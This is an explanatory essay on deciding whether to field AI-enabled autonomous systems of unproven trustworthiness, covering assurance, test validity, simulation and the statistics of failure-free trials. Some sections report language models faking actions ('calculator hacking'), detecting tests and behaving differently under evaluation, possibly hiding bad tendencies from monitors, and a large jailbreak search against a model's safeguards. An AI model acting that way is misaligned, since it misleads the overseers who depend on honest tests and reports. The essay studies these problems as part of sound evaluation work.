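# Fielding autonomous systems whose trustworthiness cannot yet be shown

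## The choice and the terms it is stated in

An AI-enabled autonomous system is a machine or a piece of software that uses AI to choose its own actions within a task, such as a truck that picks its own way across open country or a program that runs a hospital's scheduling without supervision. Defense writers call putting such a system into real use "fielding" it. A fielding authority, which may be a commander, an acquisition official, a safety board or a civil regulator, has to permit this first and normally wants evidence that the system works and does no harm. With autonomous systems, that evidence is often thin or hard to interpret when the authority has to decide.

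A program office might offer an army commander a driverless supply truck that, in trials, kept to the track, stopped for people and delivered its loads. The commander's sector has mud, smoke, broken streets and an enemy with reason to fool the truck's sensors, and nobody on the development team can say how it will behave there. If the commander accepts the truck and it works, fewer drivers will face ambush. If it fails, it may run someone down or strand a load of ammunition. If the commander declines it, soldiers will keep driving the old trucks and taking losses.

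According to David Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), the choice for the foreseeable future is between fielding autonomous systems of unknown trustworthiness and accepting that we are "bounded in what we can do" by how much valid and compelling evidence of trustworthiness we can produce. Tate wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers for the U.S. government. He compares the situation to early civil engineering, when builders often found it easier to put up a bridge than to know how much weight it would support. An unrated bridge may be sound, but its owner can only let heavy wagons cross without knowing whether it will hold, or limit traffic to loads it has already carried.

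The comparison makes autonomous systems look easier to test than they are. A bridge that bears ten tons will bear five, so a single hard test settles many easier cases. AI does not reliably behave that way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image. If the truck's software is similarly uneven, a faultless run over a mountain pass is little evidence that it can handle a flat road with a tarpaulin flapping beside it.

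### Trustworthy, trusted, assured

Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. Used correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. Used correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. In the hands of the people who are meant to work with it, it dependably gets used correctly.

For the supply truck, the first condition means that it delivers its loads at night and in mud as well as on the test range. The second means that it does not hit pedestrians, block the only road or drive into a minefield. A truck that never leaves the depot meets the second condition but not the first, so evidence of harmlessness is not enough. The third means that soldiers send the truck only where its designers meant it to go and notice in time when it needs help.

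That last condition is easy to neglect, and Tate gives two examples of the consequences. A self-driving car that occasionally requires its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom cannot be trustworthy, however good its software, because people are very bad at monitoring a task in which they have no part. The other example is AI for reading medical images. It helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that physicians behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A trial of the truck with hand-picked engineers at the console would have the same problem.

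Trustworthiness also varies with circumstances. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a paper for military testers that builds on Tate's, treats it as a property of the system that depends on the user's goals, the environment, the constraints and the level of risk. It also changes as the system learns or as the world comes to differ from the system's training data. The question "Is this truck trustworthy?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks, weather, opponents and users for which somebody proposes to approve the truck.

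Trust is a state of mind in the person who relies on the system, and it can greatly exceed the system's trustworthiness. Razin and Alexander's main case is Patriot, an American air and missile defense system of Cold War design with an automatic mode. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. In both cases the operators had the time and the means to recognize that the track was not a missile and stop the engagement, but they had been trained to trust the system when it reported something odd. Army testing before the war had included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had appeared in none of those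 tests. Razin and Alexander add that many factors contributed and that the absence of any one would have prevented the deaths, so misplaced trust is only part of the explanation.

The opposite error, distrusting a trustworthy system, does harm that is harder to see. A crew that distrusts a good autonomous truck leaves it parked, and human drivers keep making trips the truck could have spared them.

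To decide, the commander needs what Tate calls assurance, which neither trust nor trustworthiness provides. A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. The truck might be trustworthy and its crew might like it, but it would still lack assurance if the commander had no good grounds for believing it trustworthy. Assurance can also be mistaken, since good evidence is sometimes misleading.

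### What assurance depends on

In Tate's account, the level of assurance depends on whose confidence is needed, how much is needed given the risks and benefits, and how much the available evidence justifies in the particular context.

General talk of "trust" tends to obscure whose confidence is at stake. Tate's example is a 2020 paper on Pentagon testing, in which Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz make it a goal of testing to build trust with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who delegates tasks to it. Tate objects that these are separate needs. The commander needs assurance, while the operator needs to rely on the system to the right degree, which comes from interface design, training and familiarity as well as test results. Congress and the public want different things again.

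The confidence required depends on the stakes. A regulator who protects the public may tolerate less risk of injury than a manufacturer or an insurer does, and a truck that crosses empty desert at night needs weaker evidence than one that passes a school. The confidence that the evidence justifies depends on the context. The same trial record might warrant high confidence on the proving ground and very little in a ruined town. A truck can therefore lose its assurance when its unit moves, even if its software hasn't changed. It can also gain assurance without new tests if the commander gives it a job in which a failure would hurt nobody.

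Tate asks for evidence that is both valid and compelling. Evidence is valid when it bears on how the system will behave in actual use, and compelling when it is strong and clear enough to persuade the authority that has to decide. Evidence can have one quality without the other. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicized that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This had almost no validity, and Tate observes that it was irrelevant to regulators but might well have swayed the public. A mathematical analysis of the truck's braking software, by contrast, may bear directly on its behavior but fail to persuade a commander who cannot follow it. An assurance case, a written argument backed by evidence that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use, is the usual way to combine both qualities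 in one document.

### Unreliable, or merely unknown

Suppose long use has shown that one type of truck breaks down on one run in ten. That record is poor, but a commander can plan around it. If failures are independent, two trucks carrying duplicate loads will both fail about once in a hundred trips. Another type of truck has completed all thirty of its trial runs, but only on one range and in one season. Its record looks better, but in the commander's sector it may fail once in a thousand runs or once in three, so the commander cannot work out how many spares to send. Spares may not help anyway, because a flaw in shared software can stop every truck at the same flooded crossing.

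A system's trustworthiness is unknown when there is too little evidence to judge it, which can be true of excellent systems as well as dreadful ones. A truck of unknown reliability, for example, needs better testing to show whether it needs better engineering. Tate believed in 2021 that developers would soon have real systems whose use would be limited by the ability to characterize their trustworthiness, not by the trustworthiness itself. That may well be right, but it is hard to check without the missing measurements of trustworthiness.

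The distinction matters for risk acceptance, a named official's formal decision to proceed despite a known or unmeasured risk. The U.S. military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, governs such decisions. According to the passage reproduced in AcqNotes's *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a representative of the users must formally concur before anyone accepts a risk rated Serious or High, and officials must accept the risk again if experience after fielding shows it to be higher or lower than they had thought. The procedure starts from a rating, which somebody has to supply largely by judgment for the truck with thirty clean runs and no record elsewhere.

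### Who decides, and what they can refuse

Fielding usually takes several decisions in succession, and Tate notes that each needs its own argument and evidence. A safety board decides whether the truck may go onto a test range with people nearby, a decision that requires much less evidence than certification for general use. An acquisition official decides whether units may receive the truck at all. The U.S. Army calls this step materiel release, and it serves as the assurance that a system is safe, suitable and supportable. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* describes a new policy that moves the decision to Portfolio Acquisition Executives. The Army presents this as a way to speed delivery without lowering its standards. It also makes the officials who are accountable for delivering the equipment the judges of whether the evidence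 suffices, and Razin and Alexander warn that leaders under pressure for a program to succeed often commit more resources after repeated failures when they should abandon it.

After a truck is released, the commander decides whether to use it in a particular operation, and can leave it behind or confine it to one road. On public roads or in medicine, a civil regulator has comparable power to license, restrict or recall a system. For general-purpose AI, there is often no outside authority. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that risk management in that field was still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write some practices into law. Where no law applies, the developer decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

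### Two neighboring dilemmas

Two better-known problems are similar enough to the fielding choice to be confused with it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described one of them in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, such as nuclear power, and the interests that grow up around them over decades. The commander is deciding about one type of truck in one sector, and normally keeps the power to send the truck back throughout the week. In both problems, much of the missing knowledge comes only from use. Some of Collingridge's remedies also apply to the commander's problem,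 including keeping other options open and preferring technologies whose performance suffers little from errors.

His dilemma has proved less disabling than its bluntest wording suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, cites civil aviation and nuclear power, where rare and complicated failures are hard to predict but redundant safety layers, standardized designs and competent operators have kept harm low. It also finds that risks are easier to manage when a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism. Autonomous trucks fit that description only partly, because everybody understands what a collision does to a pedestrian, but a learned program misreading a scene is a much less familiar cause.

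Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem policymakers face. General-purpose AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench useless or harmful rules, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A cautious legislature has to act, because AI systems keep spreading if it does nothing, whereas a cautious fielding authority only has to withhold its signature, and the truck stays in the depot. The two kinds of decision overlap when a rule gives an authority the power to refuse a system. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions frameworks that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a new model. Each such requirement turns part of the policy question into a fielding decision about one system.

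### The choice as an argument

Stated in full, the reasoning that makes the choice look inescapable has four premises:

1. For many uses, present methods cannot show that an autonomous system is trustworthy.
2. To field a system without that showing exposes people to harm that nobody has measured.
3. To withhold the system gives up real benefits.
4. There is no third option.

It follows that for those uses the authority must either expose people to unmeasured harm or give up real benefits.

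Tate partly supports premise 1. He holds that the traditional sequence of engineering and testing can assure teams of people and autonomous systems only in the simplest cases. For general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviors, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. But Tate also thinks that assured systems are within reach with existing tools and a change in how programs are managed, so better practice could end the dilemma. Razin and Alexander expect that some gap in what people can know and control will always remain, which means the dilemma could shrink but not disappear.

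Nobody has measured the harm in premise 2, so it could be small. The benefits in premise 3 are also uncertain, which advocates of fielding can overlook. The truck spares drivers only if it delivers the loads, and nobody knows whether it will do so in the commander's sector.

Premise 4 goes beyond Tate's formulation. His alternative to fielding a system of unknown trustworthiness is to be bounded by the evidence, and an authority bounded in this way can still field a system where the evidence supports it. For example, it could let a truck drive on dry roads in daylight if there is good evidence for those conditions. An authority might also grant conditional approval, limited in time, number or use, and widen or withdraw it as evidence arrives. Whether either course avoids the dilemma depends on how far evidence gathered under one set of conditions applies under another.

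## Whether test results hold in real use

Testers watch the truck in some cases and infer how it will perform in cases they haven't watched. The inference is valid when the two sets of cases match in everything that affects whether the truck succeeds.

A system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs, so it can change when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose the truck fails on one run in a thousand in clear air and on one run in ten in smoke. If 1 percent of runs on the test range are smoky, it fails on about 0.2 percent of all runs. In a sector where 40 percent of runs are smoky, the same truck fails on about 4 percent, twenty times as often. Testers could have predicted this by changing the weights, but only if they had tested in smoke and recorded those results separately.

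The failure rate within each condition can change too. New software may handle smoke worse than the old version, and a tired crew may miss a warning that a fresh one would catch. Changing the weights on old results does not correct for these changes.

### Conditions absent from the tests

A learned system tends to handle the kinds of cases covered in its training, but its developers may not know which kinds are missing. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier whose training pictures of cats all show house cats or tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars, even though its design and code contain no errors. If the test pictures come from the same collection, they contain no cougars either, so the classifier passes. Such gaps are harder to catch when events are rare. Developers who have only a few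 pictures of a mine in the road will tend to reuse them many times, which makes the training and test sets look alike.

Sparrow and colleagues, who wrote for the Pentagon's testers, doubt that anyone can draw a representative sample of conditions for testing a complex autonomous system. The combinations of sensor inputs, stored information, missions and possible actions are too numerous to list, and nobody knows how often each will arise in use. The Army had this problem with its Patriot missile system in 2003, when friendly aircraft flew with features that none of the system's tests had included.

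OpenAI has measured how a change of conditions affects the accuracy of chatbot tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehavior in those replies to estimate the rate after release, then compared the estimate with the rate they later measured. Estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, and those from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44. The WildChat estimates identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

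The older conversations therefore gave weaker but still useful evidence. However, both collections consist of people typing to a chatbot, and moving an autonomous system from a desert test range to a ruined town may be a much bigger change.

### Opponents who adapt

An enemy who learns that the truck misreads smoke will make more smoke. This shifts the weights in the arithmetic above toward the conditions the truck handles worst. The average failure rate in trials then matters less than the highest failure rate in any condition the enemy can create, and how soon the enemy finds that condition.

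*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, says that developers usually test AI components under benign conditions. It adds that methods proven in civilian industry still need trials against someone trying to defeat them. The paper also cites field experience in Ukraine, where the ability to revise software quickly can influence battlefield outcomes within months.

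OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released in 2026, for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get a model to do many different forbidden things. According to its safety report, the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized processors to search for one. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model kept almost all of its hacking ability under the best jailbreak, completing 83.0 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks, against 83.6 percent without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10 percent of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened the defenses.

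That final zero is the result for only one attack. The next attacker will try something else, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. The company also hired four outside organizations to attack the system for more than a month and showed them the safety monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker would not see. An army could similarly tell its mock enemy exactly how the truck's sensors work. If the mock enemy still fails to stop the truck, that is better evidence than if it had been forced to guess, although the real enemy may be more inventive.

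### Updates that change the system tested

A test result applies only to the version tested. Sofia and colleagues describe the traditional sequence in defense engineering as design, build, test, certify, field and then leave unchanged. This suits a vehicle whose hull lasts for decades, but the AI models inside it may change within days or hours. A vehicle certified in 2025 may eventually run software trained on data from 2040.

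An update can introduce misbehavior that no earlier version showed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". OpenAI had not been tracking this behavior, so a clean record on known kinds of misbehavior would not have ruled it out. Williams and colleagues found only afterwards that their method of replaying old conversations would have revealed it before release.

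Many kinds of misbehavior stayed about as common from one version to the next. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the simple assumption that each of 20 kinds of misbehavior would stay as common as in the previous release. Their forecasts were no better overall, but they were closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The earlier rates were a good guide for the kinds that changed little, but nobody could tell from those rates which kinds would change.

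Sofia and colleagues favor incremental certification, in which a change to one module reopens only the parts of the safety argument that depend on that module. This needs clear boundaries between modules and a record of which evidence supports which claim. Engineers may be able to trace the effects of a new radio driver, but retraining the truck's vision network could alter its response to any scene, so most of the safety argument may need to be reopened.

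Systems that keep learning in the field pose the same problem even without a formal update. Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting such a system learn but preventing it from acting on what it has learned until someone has reviewed it. This keeps the system in use tied to the one that was tested, but it also means the system adapts more slowly.

### Operators who behave differently in trials

Breast screening is the best-measured example of a gap between trials and practice. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the radiologist will look again. American clinics adopted it widely after promising laboratory studies.

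*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Constance Lehman and colleagues, 2015) tested computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice. The study compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. At 66 facilities, 271 radiologists read the mammograms, which came from 323,973 women. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

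| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the radiologist caught (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | 4.1 | 4.1 |

CAD improved none of the measures. The study did not assign women to a method at random, so differences between clinics or patients might have hidden a benefit. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the results of radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD, although the margin of error ranged from a large drop to almost no drop.

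Several things could explain the result. Laboratory studies usually include far more cancers than a screening clinic sees. In a clinic, where perhaps five women in a thousand have cancer, nearly all of the software's marks are false alarms, so a radiologist may learn to ignore them. Or the radiologist may look less carefully when the software marks nothing. Either way, testing the software on stored images would not reveal the problem, because it comes from how people use the software.

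The later Swedish trial MASAI avoided this weakness by testing newer AI inside a working screening program. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which AI scored the image first. Low-scoring images went to one radiologist and high-scoring images to two, with the AI's marks to help them. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other, and that the AI-supported group required 44 percent less reading work.

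Extra detections could include harmless cancers, so the investigators also counted interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next appointment. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference was too small to prove that AI support was better, but it met the trial's standard for showing that it was no worse.

MASAI measured the radiologists and the software together, doing the job clinics would use them for. Its results apply most directly to programs like Sweden's. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and many American clinics have only one radiologist read each image, so they have no second reading to eliminate. A similar trial of the supply truck would put ordinary soldiers at the console, on long shifts with other work to do, and count loads delivered and people hurt.

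### Systems that behave differently when they detect a test

In 2015, U.S. regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed emissions tests using software that detected laboratory tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule deliberately, but a learned system might acquire a similar one without anyone intending it, if training rewards different behavior in situations that look like tests.

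Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for an AI model's ability to tell a test from real use. They have mostly looked for it in large language models, the AI behind chatbots and many software agents. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search that text for remarks about being tested.

In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn described measurements that his organization, Apollo Research, made with OpenAI. In an experimental model, evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent early in a training run to 20.6 percent late in it. The researchers then edited the model's reasoning to see whether its remarks about being evaluated affected its behavior. Covert behavior increased when they removed the remarks and decreased when they inserted similar ones into reasoning that had none. Both effects were partial, and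 Hobbhahn cautioned that removing visible text may leave whatever produced it in place.

Studies from 2026 show that many models can now detect tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did best in its family. Some of the apparent skill in such studies can be an artifact, because the models' judgments also depended on which company's model had written the transcript.

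Williams and colleagues found an even starker contrast with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Both studies asked the model directly, so they measured whether it can detect a test. It is less clear whether models act on this awareness without prompting. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that a reasoning model's statements about being tested have little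 effect on its behavior. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), an earlier experiment that adjusted models' internal signals of test awareness found effects that varied in both size and direction. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave worse in a test because it detects that nothing real is at stake. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that models behave better in tests and subtract a margin from the results to correct for it.

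A lack of remarks about testing is also hard to interpret. Apollo found remarks about alignment testing in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 percent from a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, says its concern could increase if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks outsiders can't tell whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

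Apollo cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic's report on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

One partial remedy is to adjust a model's internal activity during a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, then used this method to make it behave as it did with real users. Testers need access to the model's internals to do this. Another partial remedy is to make the test look like real use. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks* reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 percent of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, close to its rate for real conversations.

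All these measurements concern language models, so they are weak evidence about a truck whose controller only turns camera images into steering commands. They become relevant if the army has a language model plan the truck's missions.

### Assessing the decision as well as the outcome

An autonomous truck can make a bad decision and still reach its destination, for example if it fails to notice a minefield but happens to miss every mine. A tester who checks only whether the truck arrived will count that run as a success. Sparrow and colleagues concluded in 2018 that mission results and "black box" testing, which examines only inputs and outputs, could not verify a complex autonomous system's decisions.

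One proposal divides a decision into three stages: perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, reasoning works out what is likely to happen next, and selection picks an action. Testers would record the system's internal description at each stage and compare it with what was really there. If a self-driving truck hits a wall, the record could show whether the truck failed to detect the wall, misjudged its stopping distance or ranked speed above safety. Each fault needs a different repair and predicts different failures elsewhere.

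Sparrow and colleagues applied this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, while the investigation was still open. The car might have mistaken her for a harmless object, misjudged her position, expected her to be clear of the road in time, or identified the hazard and left the response to the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report in 2019 found faults at more than one stage, which a count of collisions per mile would not have revealed. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it lost the tracking history it needed to predict her path. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

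Some faults are hard to fix without creating new risks. The radar in Tesla's driver-assistance system gave many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers made the system ignore those objects to prevent needless and dangerous stops. Drivers then had to watch for anything parked in the road, and two cars hit stationary fire trucks at 60 miles an hour. Sparrow and colleagues thought the system had probably worked as designed. If so, the designers would have to give drivers a task that people can perform reliably, as well as improving the system's perception.

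One limit of the method is that a machine's internal description of a scene may look nothing like a human's, so testers may struggle to say what a correct one would be. Sparrow and colleagues also concede that some AI cannot be cleanly divided into the three stages. For language models, written reasoning is a partial substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute found that monitors that read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning remained effective at catching unwanted actions, while monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable. This supports looking inside the system, as long as the written reasoning reflects what drives the behavior.

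Later military work puts more emphasis on when to test. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*. The report found that the department had not yet developed a standard, repeatable way to test such systems and urged it to keep testing them throughout their lives. The Pentagon's developmental test office published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025.

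That September, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposed a checklist for the same office. The test lead would review how developers built a system and use the answers to plan the trials. For example, testers should test the hardware up to its limits if the developers have defined them, and otherwise push it until it fails. Pomales and Charnetzki call the result a trustworthiness metric, but it measures the care that went into development and gives no failure rate. They were still looking for partners to try the checklist.

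### What simulation adds

A simulator can run the truck through thousands of smoky streets in a night, including ones too dangerous to stage with real people. Testers can also use it to find conditions in which the truck fails. Sparrow and colleagues want testers to explore a system's "decision envelope", much as test pilots explore the speeds and heights at which an aircraft remains controllable. A tester might gradually thicken the simulated smoke until the truck stops recognizing a pedestrian, then run the limited number of live trials near that point.

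These results are evidence about the real truck only if the simulator reproduces whatever the truck's decisions depend on. Simulated smoke may look right to a person but scatter a laser beam wrongly, in which case the simulated truck will fail in different places from the real one. To check the simulator, the developers have to use it to predict the results of real runs that they did not use to build it, then compare the predictions with the actual results. A good match in desert dust gives some reason to trust the simulator in similar dust, but much less reason to trust it in a burning town.

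OpenAI's replayed conversations are a simulation of this kind, and Williams and colleagues compared the rates of misbehavior they predicted with the rates measured in real use. Across three releases, the predicted and measured rates were closely correlated (0.91). When the frequency of a kind of misbehavior changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, the method was right 92 percent of the time and the older tests 54 percent.

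The researchers' least accurate prediction was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference between old and new users. Most of the error remained, so that part came from differences between the simulated environment and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers would have had no sign that this estimate was so far off if they had not compared it with real use.

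Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their actions change files and send messages. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model generate the tools' responses, using past responses and a copy of the relevant code. A third model then compared simulated runs with real ones. It picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of this information and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of it, which is close to chance. This is a demanding test of realism, but a simulation can look real and still give the wrong failure rate. There is more direct evidence from replaying GPT-5.4's own work in the simulation, where the rates of misbehavior were similar to the real ones.

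Even an accurate simulator can miss rare catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

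## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

A test record with no failures rules out frequent failures but not rarer ones. The more trials there are, the rarer any remaining failures must be, and school mathematics is enough to calculate how rare.

Suppose the supply truck has the same probability p of failing on every run, and no run affects another. The truck completes one run with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A truck that fails on average once in a hundred runs will complete thirty in a row about 74 percent of the time, so thirty clean runs barely distinguish it from a perfect truck. It will complete 299 in a row slightly less than 5 percent of the time.

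Testers turn this around. They choose the failure rate they want to rule out, p₀, and find the number of clean runs that a truck that bad would achieve at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p₀). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p₀, ln(1 − p₀) is about −p₀, the minimum n is about 3/p₀. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. Thirty clean runs show only that a truck probably fails less than about once in ten runs, so they barely distinguish it from a truck known to break down once in ten.

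Testers say that such a result holds "at 95 percent confidence". This describes how reliably the test rejects a truck that fails once in a hundred runs, not the chance that a truck that passed is good enough. If the army tested a hundred designs that all failed at that rate, about five would pass the 299-run test by luck, and all of those would be bad. The 95 percent level is a convention. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 69 clean runs at 50 percent confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, and 459 at 99 percent.

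### What one failure does to the count

If the truck fails once, the testers need a number of runs in which a bad truck would have no more than one failure at most 5 percent of the time. They add the probability of exactly one failure to the earlier formula:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ + n p₀(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The answer is now about 4.7/p₀, so a single failure raises the requirement by nearly 60 percent.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
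|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Fails less than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The testers have to decide before they start how many failures they will allow. If they plan 299 runs and extend the test to 473 only after a failure, a truck that fails once in a hundred runs has about a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

Developers usually repair the fault that caused a failure. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. A cautious tester therefore starts counting failure-free testing from zero after a repair.

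A truck that meets the claim can still fail these tests. One that fails on average once in 200 runs, half the rate the 1-in-100 claim allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 runs without failure. To be likely to pass, a truck has to be much more reliable than the claim requires.

All these numbers depend on the runs being independent, the failure rate being constant and the trials representing real use. Thirty runs on one dry afternoon may be little more informative than a few, because none of them can reveal a fault that stops the truck only in rain.

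### Driving a car until it has proved itself

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, p₀ is 0.0000000109, and n comes to 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the formula gives about 435 million miles, which would take the same fleet about twenty years.

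Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers, and a moderately safer fleet would probably fail the test. Cars with a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would cause an average of 2.4 deaths over that distance, so they would have only about a 9 percent chance of causing none.

To show that such a fleet is safer than human drivers, testers have to let deaths occur and count them. Kalra and Paddock first estimated that this would take about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the safer fleet about 43. A count of 43 varies by chance by roughly its square root, which is between six and seven. For 95 percent confidence, the gap must be 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths, which is the difference between the two counts.

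The expected gap is therefore just large enough, but chance will make the observed gap smaller about half the time. The fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take 518 years, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, it would need to drive 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years. The human death rate would change in the meantime. Between 1994 and 2013, it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

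Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that cars are safe before their release. They assumed a fleet of a hundred cars, which was more than any company had in 2016. Firms such as Waymo have since run far more cars, largely to carry passengers. Strigini still defended the conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor its use changes, in an exchange quoted in Derek Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025).

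### Claims beyond any feasible test

Aviation engineers had already faced a more extreme version of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that critical systems on civil airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

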